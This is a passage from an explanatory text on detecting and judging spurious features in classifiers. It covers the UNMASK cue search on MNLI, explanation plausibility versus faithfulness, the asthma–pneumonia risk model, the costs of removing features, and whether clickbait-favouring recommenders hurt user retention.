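Testing a model on new data can show whether it relies on a suspected feature only if the feature no longer reliably predicts the correct label in those data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested both models on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, and on HANS, whose pairs share many words whether or not one sentence implies the other. For example,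 "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it.

| | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| RoBERTa | 84.3% | 74.5% |

The two models look similar on SNLI, but BERT is almost useless on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers wrote sentences for both SNLI and MNLI under similar instructions, so the datasets share many accidental cues. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this is a problem for methods that find cues by comparing datasets, because these methods assume that at least one dataset is free of the cue.

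A drop in accuracy on new data doesn't show which feature caused it, so it helps to group the new examples by whether the suspected cue is misleading. If the mistakes are concentrated in the group where it misleads, the cue is a likely cause. If they are spread evenly across the groups, something else has probably changed.

### An automated version for text

UNMASK, a program built by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for cues and then tests whether a classifier uses them. On MNLI, it first gave the language model GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs, without their labels, in batches of 40. For each batch, GPT-4o proposed up to five superficial patterns and wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false. One rule checks whether the second sentence contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each of the resulting 625 rules matched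 its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. The program then discarded rules that still didn't work and merged near-duplicates, which left 172.

The program then ran every rule on the labelled pairs. It looked for associations between rules and labels in 70% of the pairs and checked whether they held in the other 30%. It measured each association by an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. For example, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. The program required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 comparisons, and about 26 of these could pass at the usual 5% level by chance, so the program also corrected for the number of comparisons. It ranked the rules that passed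 and kept the top ten.

These ten rules describe the data, but a classifier trained on the data may not use them. To find out, the program first ran a version of the group test. It took pairs where a rule was true but its usual label was wrong, and checked whether the classifier still predicted that label more often than when the rule was false. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten rules.

The last step was a counterfactual test, which compares the classifier's output on an input with its output on an edited copy. GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs so that the rule became false but the correct label stayed the same. Running the rule again checked the first condition, and Qwen3-32B judged the second. If an edit failed, GPT-4o got feedback and tried again. The program confirmed a rule if the edits lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three points on average,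 with a p-value below 0.01. Five of the ten rules show the range of results:

| Rule | Associated label | Average drop for BERT | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 15.0 points | 106 | Both |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 11.1 points | 93 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 7.9 points | 421 | Both |
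| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 6.8 points | 78 | BERT only |
| A word like "always" in the first, one like "never" in the second | Contradicts | 7.4 points | 27 | Neither model |

The program confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and it confirmed the same rules across three training runs of each model. For RoBERTa, the other four rules passed the group test but failed the counterfactual test, which is a good reason not to rely on the group test alone.

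Some of the failures are more convincing than others. The rule about "always" and "never" had the highest odds ratio of the ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But the rule's average drop was nearly as large as the one for negation words, and 27 pairs are too few to tell such a drop from chance. RoBERTa's result for the rule about "there" and "no" is better evidence, because it comes from 78 pairs and has a p-value of 0.91.

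The confirmed rules also need some caution. The program found that both models rely on shared words, with similar test statistics, yet RoBERTa did 22 points better on HANS. One possible reason is that rewriting a sentence to share fewer words also makes the implication harder to recognise, so part of the drop may come from the added difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed. When several cues occur in one input, GPT-4o also removes them together, so the drop for each rule is an upper limit on its own effect. A count of confirmed rules is therefore a poor way to rank two models. The size of each effect and accuracy on inputs where the cue misleads are more useful.

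The edits seem mostly sound. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue.

The program confirmed none of its rules on film reviews. It found ten rules in each of two collections, IMDB and SST-2, such as whether a review contains "superb" or "excellent", but only eight on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test. The average odds ratios were around 5, but the average drops were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because words of praise are part of what the task measures, not an accident of the data. The design of the test probably contributed too. An edit that must keep a review positive is likely to replace "excellent" with another word of praise, and a classifier that has learned both words is unlikely to change its prediction. The researchers tested only BERT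 here, with a single training run.

The tests can establish that a classifier relies on a feature, but a person still has to judge whether it should. On CivilComments, the program confirmed ten rules for both models. The largest drop, about 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are obviously relevant to whether a comment is toxic.

### Better explanations without a better model

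Reviewers naturally prefer a model whose explanations highlight sensible features. Such explanations are plausible, but they may not be faithful. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people think the model should use, and faithfulness is how correctly it describes what the model does. If a network relies on a coloured square in the corner, a heat map that highlights the square is faithful but looks implausible. A map that highlights the clothing looks more sensible, and only someone who had tested the network would know that it was wrong.

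Dembinsky and colleagues examined what happens when developers train a network to produce more plausible explanations. They used a mask of the clothing in each picture to represent the area a person would say the network should use. Two of their training methods penalised the network when its heat map put weight outside the mask or did not match it. Two others used the mask to alter the training pictures. One added copies that showed only the clothing, and the other trained the network to be unsure when the clothing was missing.

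Dembinsky and colleagues then tested the networks on pictures in which the shortcut no longer matched the label. Penalising the heat maps increased the share of heat-map weight inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on these pictures by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Both accuracy figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose each method's strength using its accuracy on the same shifted pictures.

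The added copies worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, as the corner square was. They helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the whole picture, because the cut-out clothing was still tinted. The pictures were small and artificial, so the gains may not be the same size on medical images. But the experiment shows that agreement with a mask can rise a lot while the network's behaviour changes little.

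Neither kind of improvement necessarily made the heat maps more faithful. The researchers measured faithfulness by altering the areas that a heat map ranked as most important and checking whether this changed the network's output more than altering the other areas did. In one case with a strong corner square, combining all four methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but made its heat maps less faithful even though they were much more plausible. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network had. The untreated network's heat maps could score well on faithfulness because they highlighted the square.

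Somebody comparing two networks by their heat maps could therefore prefer the one whose developers had trained the heat maps, even if both networks rely on the same shortcut almost equally. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Researchers can compare the networks without relying on how the heat maps look by showing each network the shortcut alone, or by measuring its accuracy on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

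### Whether explanations are still needed

Explanations may seem redundant if direct tests determine whether a model relies on a cue. UNMASK strengthens this objection because it found its rules without explaining any predictions. It also found surface patterns in preference data for reward models, where there was no classifier to explain. A full run on MNLI cost less than ten dollars in language-model fees.

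Testing requires a suspected cue, and how researchers search for one makes a difference. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with simpler searches on CivilComments. The ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, and none referred to any of the dataset's eight identities. UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight but missed "male" and "female". When the researchers used the rules to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced groups, accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. The best of the simpler searches, which passed single words through the same statistical filter, raised it to 68.2%.

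UNMASK also cannot find a cue that nobody can write as a short rule about the text, such as a topic or a writing style, and its rules do not apply to images. An explanation can reveal a cue that nobody had listed, as LIME did with the snow behind the wolves. It also starts from what a particular model does, whereas UNMASK starts from the dataset and may examine patterns that the model ignores. Both can miss a blurred background. The simpler searches in the comparison didn't use explanations either, so it is still unclear whether UNMASK or explanations find more of the cues that matter.

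Both tests are easy enough to run on a text classifier. Any cue found in one model should then be tested the same way in the other, because the second model may rely on it just as much even if its explanations didn't show it.

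## Decide whether the feature should count against the model

A test can confirm that a model relies on a feature without showing that the feature is bad. BERT relies on insults to recognise toxic comments, for instance, and nobody would want it to stop. Someone who judges features by how odd they look will reject some sound models and accept some dangerous ones. It is better to ask, in this order:

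1. Will the association between the feature and the label hold in deployment?
2. Will acting on the model's predictions change the association?
3. Does using the feature harm something that the label leaves out?
4. Who is competent to say?

### What each question asks

Whether an association holds depends on the deployment. It may hold for new photographs from another city but not for those from another continent. No correlation holds under every possible condition, so requiring one to do so would count against every feature. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who want correlations to generalise rarely say to which data. Whoever is choosing the classifier should therefore name the place, the period and the users, then ask what produces the association and whether the same cause will operate there.

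The question about acting on predictions matters when a prediction affects what happens next. For example, a prediction of a patient's risk can change the patient's treatment.

Harm is a separate question from stability because a stable feature can still do damage, as clickbait wording may. Bell and Wang give the example of an image generator that draws nurses as women and chief executives as men. Most nurses in the world are women and most heads of S&P 500 companies are men, so the correlation also exists outside the data. People may still object that the pictures reinforce a stereotype. Whether a model should show the world as it is or as it could be is a question of values, which we can't settle with a test set.

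Whether a feature is relevant and whether a person would use it are both weaker tests. Relevance depends on which labels exist. Bell and Wang show a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, in which an angler poses with a catch. Its label is "tench", a kind of fish, and the angler counts as irrelevant only because "angler" is not one of the thousand categories. The second test is weaker because visual perception varies between cultures, and developers often want a model to notice things that people miss. A feature that no person would use deserves investigation, but that alone is no reason to reject it.

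Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. The right expert depends on the question. A technician may know best how a mark got into an X-ray, a ward doctor how colleagues will use a risk score, and a rejected job applicant how the rejection affected them. Bell and Wang cite a proposal by Lopez-Paz and others that parties with different interests, including developers and users, should define the tests a model must pass.

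### The questions applied to four features

| Feature | Will it hold in deployment? | Will acting on predictions change it? | Does it harm something the label omits? | Who can say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's marker in a chest X-ray | Not at a new hospital | Probably not | Not mainly, since a wrong diagnosis counts as an error | Radiology technicians |
| Flowers around an insect | Depends on who takes the pictures | Probably not | Usually not | The people who will use the classifier |
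| An applicant's gender in a hiring model | Often | It may strengthen it | Yes | Lawyers, applicants |
| Very frequent outpatient visits | Probably | Yes, if the hospital cuts the visits | Not obviously | Doctors |

The marker is a leaked identifier. Bell and Wang explain that in the pneumonia study by Zech and others, technicians placed a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and its position differed slightly between hospitals, which revealed where the X-ray was taken. The token contains no information about the patient's lungs.

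Image backgrounds are less clear-cut. Flowers often appear with insects in ImageNet, and some researchers call them spurious because they aren't part of the insect. But a gardener who photographs an insect to identify it will usually have flowers in the picture too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) suggests testing the classifier on real photographs that contain the suspected feature but not the object. If it reports a bee in a picture of flowers without one, it is using the background as a substitute for the bee. That would rarely matter to the gardener, but it would ruin the results of an automatic camera that photographs a flower bed all day.

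Accuracy is an especially poor guide to whether a model should use a protected attribute, such as race or gender, on which the law restricts discrimination. Amazon built a screening tool that ranked women's résumés lower because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. If a company keeps favouring men, gender will keep predicting whom it hires, and each round of hiring guided by the model will add more examples of the same kind. Some uses of a protected attribute may be justified, such as a medical model's use of gender, and some do less harm than others. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Bell and Wang think this is unlikely to do much harm through stereotyping, though such a model may misjudge the hair colour of blond men.

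In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving it. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. This apparent mistake makes sense because many of these patients are on dialysis and come in once or twice a week for regular care. The feature is valid for predicting readmission, but the low predicted risk would be a poor reason to cut the visits, since they may be what keeps the risk low.

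### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

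A less accurate model with readable rules learned the pattern that Lipton describes, in which a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. People without medical training can see that this is strange, but it took doctors to explain it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and this more aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

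The association was therefore real, and held-out patients would have confirmed it. The danger comes from the difference between two probabilities:

P(death | asthma, usual care) and P(death | asthma, treated at home).

The records contain patients' outcomes under the care they received, but the decision to send somebody home depends on their risk without that care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 patients with asthma die under intensive care, 20 would die at home, and 11 of every 100 other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly gives asthma patients a 5% risk and ranks them as the safer group. If a hospital sent them home because of this ranking, their deaths would rise from 5 to 20 in every 100.

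The explanation rests on the doctors' judgement rather than on a comparison of treated and untreated patients. If people with asthma also arrive earlier in the illness, part of their advantage might remain even if they were treated at home. Testing this by experiment would mean withholding care from some of them, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical.

The researchers chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the neural networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried about unknown faults. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed.

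Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a more flexible model that people can still read:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. The model used only ten pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so making the model readable sacrificed little accuracy.

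The asthma term again lowered the risk. An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose a patient's other features give log-odds of −2.2, or a risk of 10%, and the asthma term is −0.3, an invented figure. The model then predicts 7.6%. Setting the term to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 15.4%. The new value has to come from medical knowledge, because the records do not contain it.

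In the model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had missed both patterns. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating before changing either term.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that the unedited model is right for a health insurer but wrong for choosing treatment. The insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, so the forecast should reflect the extra attention doctors give patients with asthma. Learning such patterns raises a model's score on the test set, so the edited model may well score lower even though it is safer to use.

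### Odd features that turn out to be valid

The asthma rule and the dialysis pattern look equally wrong at first, but both describe the records correctly. Deleting every surprising term would have made the readmission model worse.

An odd feature sometimes comes from how people recorded the data. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate hardly changes between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range that runs from a resting pulse to a racing one. No patient in the dataset had a recorded value in that range. Staff had apparently entered 0 for normal readings as well as missing ones, and 91% of the patients had a 0. The curve is no reason to reject the model, but a hospital that entered actual readings would give it values that were absent from its training data. Caruana also warns about jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human habits or policies and may disappear if the habit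 or policy changes.

One way to organise the review is to measure where experts and data disagree. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* examines the decision to remove a breathing tube from a child in intensive care. A program learned rules that each described a group of patients, and clinicians rated how likely each group was to do well. The researchers ranked the rules twice, once by these ratings and once by the outcomes in the data. They divided the difference between the two ranks by the standard deviation of the ratings, so a disagreement with the data counted for more when the clinicians agreed with each other. A rule 15 places apart in the two rankings scores 30 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but 10 if it is 1.5.

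A high score identifies a rule for reviewers to examine but doesn't show which side is wrong. Reviewers can also test their explanation for the rule. If dialysis explains why frequent visitors seldom return as inpatients, the effect should be weaker among frequent visitors who are not on dialysis.

There is some evidence that expert review removes the right things. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes an earlier study in which people rated rules that a program had learned from medical data. Using their ratings did not improve predictions on the test set, but it did on a different sample of data, as one would expect if they had mostly discarded rules that worked only where the original data came from. An organisation that judged the review by validation accuracy would have missed this benefit.

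### What removing a feature can cost

Even when suspicion of a feature is justified, a model trained without it can be less accurate. One reason is that the feature may carry information that the rest of the input lacks. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that accuracy can fall even when the feature carries no such information.

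Their argument concerns models with more features than training examples, where many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Take a quantity y that depends on three core features:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃.

The core features also completely determine a spurious feature, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The single training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit this example. Without s, the prediction is 2z₁, and the sum is 4. With s, the prediction is z₁ + s, and the sum is 2. This prediction equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ in terms of the core features.

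| New case | True y | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃. Relying on the spurious feature amounts to a guess about them, which happens to be right for z₂ and wrong for z₃. Removing the feature therefore lowers accuracy for people who differ from the training example in z₂ and raises it for those who differ in z₃. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data, so that the spurious feature and the label are independent, doesn't guarantee that removing the feature will help.

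The researchers found similarly unequal effects in neural networks. They trained one network on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with and without a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
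| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The average fell by one point, but one group gained almost 26 points and another lost almost 11. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake harms each group, which the average does not show.

Labels can also make removing a feature look more harmful than it is. In a second experiment, Khani and Liang hid 17 identity terms from a classifier of toxic comments, and its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy dropped by 40 points on the toxic ones and rose by 19 on the others. But the people who labelled the data had marked some harmless statements as toxic, such as one that only says a user is gay, so part of the lost accuracy was agreement with their prejudice.

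These experiments used 1,000 labelled examples or fewer. In a third experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, so it should be smaller for models trained on plenty of data.

Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the lipstick network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without that input on both the original and the new labels. The new network was 83.2% accurate overall and 58.7% on people with earrings only, so it kept most of the benefit of removing the input while losing almost no overall accuracy.

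### When another feature takes its place

Removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose y and the training example stay the same, but there are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The smallest weights that fit the example put 2/3 on each of these features. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1, which increases the damage when s₁ is misleading.

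Khani and Liang saw a mild version of this in the lipstick task. When they removed an input for hair colour, accuracy on people wearing earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, because the network relied more on earrings.

Caruana advises leaving suspicious features in during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and then editing its terms. If the researchers had removed asthma from the pneumonia data before training, the model might have assigned some of asthma's apparent benefit to wheezing or chronic lung disease, where the pattern would have been harder to recognise. This approach works only for models with separate terms to edit. Anyone who removes a feature from a neural network and retrains it has to repeat the reliance tests on every feature that could take the removed one's place.

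### Adapting an unstable feature to its new setting

A feature whose relationship to the label changes between settings can still be useful if the model learns the new relationship. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) does this without labels from deployment. It uses a stable feature, one with the same relationship to the label in every setting, to work out how the unstable feature currently relates to the label.

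Suppose that the shape of a digit identifies its class correctly 75% of the time in every setting. Red used to indicate class 1, but in deployment only 10% of red digits belong to it. Nobody knows this yet. Labelling the red digits by shape puts 30% of them in class 1, made up of 7.5% that belong there and 22.5% that do not. If ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of these provisional labels on the two classes, the true share is

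(0.30 + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10.

Red is now good evidence against class 1, and the model can combine it with shape. The published method uses probabilities instead of definite labels, but the correction is the same.

In a simulation of this kind, ordinary training gave 9.9% accuracy in the new setting, and a method that relied only on the stable feature reached 74.9%. The adapted model reached 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The gains on real images were smaller. On the sketches in PACS, adaptation raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%, and on the Camelyon17 cancer slides all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

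The proof requires that the stable and unstable features be independent of each other within each class, and that the stable model's probabilities be accurate. Eastwood and colleagues consider finding such a model perhaps the greatest practical difficulty. The method did also do well in one simulation that broke the independence condition. It also needs plenty of unlabelled cases from the new setting, and a feature whose meaning doesn't change again once the model has adapted. Adaptation only deals with associations that fail in deployment. A hiring model that adapted its use of gender to each new employer would still discriminate, even though its predictions would be more accurate.

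## Choose when the goal, such as user retention, is hard to measure

A news site wants readers to come back, but it can train a model only on records of what they clicked. Finding out whether they stay may take months, and the site has to choose a model before then.

### How a recommender learns to reward clickbait

A recommender usually uses a classifier to estimate how likely a user is to click on each item, then a ranking formula to decide which items go at the top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the core of this formula is typically a weighted sum of predicted actions, such as clicks and likes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users that sets these weights according to its business goals. Its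 central business metric is total engagement.

In a hypothetical example, readers click on 4% of the articles they see under plain headlines, but on 6% when the same articles have headlines like "You'll never believe who tripped on the red carpet". A classifier trained to match these clicks learns a weight for such wording that multiplies the predicted odds of a click by about 1.5. With such a headline, an article that 4% of readers would open under a plain headline can rank above a plainly headlined one that 5% would open. If the two styles are equally common, a classifier that couldn't see the wording would have to predict 5% for both, and it would do worse on held-out clicks.

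El-Arini and Tang (2014) explain in *News Feed FYI* that clickbait posts on Facebook tended to get many clicks, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. Publishers who notice this have a reason to write more clickbait.

### What the argument for the less accurate model needs

Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 for choosing a less accurate recommender that avoids clickbait. They reasoned that a practitioner who cannot measure user retention may still know how a model's behaviour affects it. Their example was hypothetical, as they trained no recommender and wrote only that clickbait "may hurt user retention".

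The argument needs three separate claims to be true:

- Clickbait wording raises clicks.
- The more accurate model relies on that wording.
- Seeing more clickbait makes people less likely to come back.

Clickbait wording probably raises clicks for many publishers, but not by definition. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024), which uses an archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy, distinguishes clickbait as a style from clickbait as whatever attracts the most clicks. The style may not attract the most clicks, and it annoys some readers. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) estimated that clickbait-style tweets about articles with ordinary headlines probably brought the New York Times, the Economist and HuffPost more retweets, likes and replies, though these are not clicks. If the wording doesn't attract clicks at a particular site, a well-trained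 model will give it little weight, and the site has no dilemma.

Explanations help a developer assess the claim about the model, and the developer can check it by rewriting headlines in a plain style and measuring how far each model's predicted probability falls. Finding out whether clickbait drives people away requires evidence about people, which neither explanations nor rewritten headlines provide.

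### Whether clickbait drives people away

Facebook's public statements show that users disliked clickbait. In a survey that El-Arini and Tang report, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook therefore began to rank links lower if people clicked and came straight back, or if many clicked but few liked or commented. Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that people were still complaining. A team at Facebook had labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they exaggerated the article or withheld information needed to understand it. A program then learned which phrases were common in those headlines but not in others. In *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (2017), Facebook said it was extending the work to more languages.

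The 2014 and 2016 announcements give no figures for retention. People can dislike something but keep using the service that shows it. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (2017) describes an experiment with 2,057 American adults in which clickbait headlines on political articles led to more negative reactions than ordinary ones, but those reactions don't show whether people would stop using a service either.

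The most direct evidence comes from a Facebook test reported by Cunningham and colleagues. The company gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that score an item's quality instead of its expected clicks. Disabling the terms for clickbait and "ads farms" had the biggest impact. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active. Stopping the test after a month would have made the quality terms look bad for business.

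This supports Ribeiro and colleagues' argument, but the evidence has some gaps. Facebook disabled several terms at once, so clickbait may not explain all of the later decline. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from an internal document and the two-year result from a book, and they do not say how large the decline was. Lower activity also isn't quite the same as people leaving.

YouTube's experience is similar but harder to interpret. In 2012 it began to use watch time as well as clicks, because people were clicking on videos that didn't match their titles. In its own account of the change, YouTube says that views immediately dropped by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues cite this account as evidence that retention increased in the long term, but it contains no retention figure.

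YouTube later demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but that by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. YouTube puts the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. Watch time is only a stand-in for retention, and YouTube no longer treats all of it as equally good. It asks some viewers to rate videos and counts the time spent on a video as "valued" only if they give it four or five stars out of five.

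Google measured a slow change in behaviour more carefully in its advertising experiments. Like a headline, an advertisement in search results can mislead users about the page it links to. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that users' willingness to click on advertisements changed over time with the quality of those they had seen. In ten tests of different changes, this willingness moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Google had already changed how it ranked advertisements in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It later cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business.

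These experiments show that people learn from disappointing clicks, but they measured clicks on advertisements, not whether people kept using Google. Users may also tolerate a lot of advertising. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the advertisements increased time on the platform by only 6%.

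*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change which helps in the short run seldom does harm in the long run, but they named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Besides the cases from Facebook and YouTube, the paper includes one from Bing, which deliberately made its search results less relevant for some users. These users at first put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually came back less often.

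The workshop participants' view that reversals are rare is informed opinion, since little systematic evidence is public. They also thought that publications overstate reversals because reversals make interesting stories, which is a reason for caution about the Facebook and YouTube cases. Still, the cases agree with each other and there is a plausible mechanism. Clickbait probably lowers retention on some services, but this evidence doesn't give a figure that another site could use.

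Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing the newest posts first. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The ordinary feeds in such comparisons also used quality terms, so the results don't show what click prediction achieves alone. Still, a site that abandoned a good click model because it promoted clickbait could easily lose more readers than it kept by reducing clickbait.

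### How small a loss of users cancels the gain

Suppose that 95% of a site's users in any week are still using it the next week. If everyone is equally likely to leave, the average user stays for 1/0.05 = 20 weeks. With c clicks per user per week and a weekly retention of r, the average number of clicks over a user's whole stay is

V = c / (1 − r).

Suppose a recommender that favours clickbait raises weekly clicks by 5%. It breaks even when 1.05 / (1 − r) = 1 / 0.05, which gives a weekly retention r of 0.9475 and an average stay of about 19 weeks. So a fall in retention from 95% to 94.75%, or one more user in 400 leaving each week, cancels the gain.

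Such a small change is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

users in each group, where p is the retention rate. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The first number in the bracket comes from the 5% level and the second from the 80% chance. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.0025, n is about 122,000. A smaller gain in clicks allows a smaller loss of users, and so needs a much bigger experiment:

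| Gain in clicks | Retention that cancels it | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.50% | 30,400 |
| 5% | 94.75% | 121,600 |
| 2% | 94.90% | 760,000 |
| 1% | 94.95% | 3,040,000 |

By contrast, a site can often see the gain in clicks within days. It can therefore be confident that a new recommender increases clicks long before it knows whether the recommender harms retention.

A longer experiment makes the difference easier to detect. After eight weeks at these rates, 66.3% of the original users would remain in one group and 65.0% in the other, and about 19,000 users per group would be enough to detect the difference. But this assumes the harm begins in the first week. If readers take months to lose patience, as Facebook's test suggests, an eight-week experiment could show no difference, or even one in the wrong direction.

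The formula for V also treats every click as equally valuable. If a click that disappoints the reader is worth less to the site than one that leads to a read article, a smaller drop in retention is enough to make the clickbait model the worse choice. Newcomers also usually leave sooner than regulars, so a site should use its own retention curve instead of a constant 95%.

### Measuring retention directly

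Ribeiro and colleagues' argument applies less to the largest platforms, which can measure retention by giving two random groups of users different recommenders and waiting. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month experiment at Pinterest with around 12 million users in each group. By the formula above, a company with groups that large could detect a fall in weekly retention of 0.025 points, a tenth of the fall in the example. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) analyses an advertising experiment that ran for nine years on a random 0.5% of users.

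Smaller services can run this comparison too. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a test on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, that compared a recommender designed to retain users with one designed to produce as many matches as possible. The test ran for four weeks in late 2025 with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The researchers also checked whether companies left the platform, in case the retention recommender was keeping users while driving companies away. But people on such a platform can come into contact with both groups, which blurs the difference between the two.

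Most experiments are much too short to measure retention over months. Sigerson and colleagues report that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, and that platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) attributes short and small experiments to limited resources and pressure for quick results. Its own experiment, at the music service Pandora, ran for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, some effects of advertising were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

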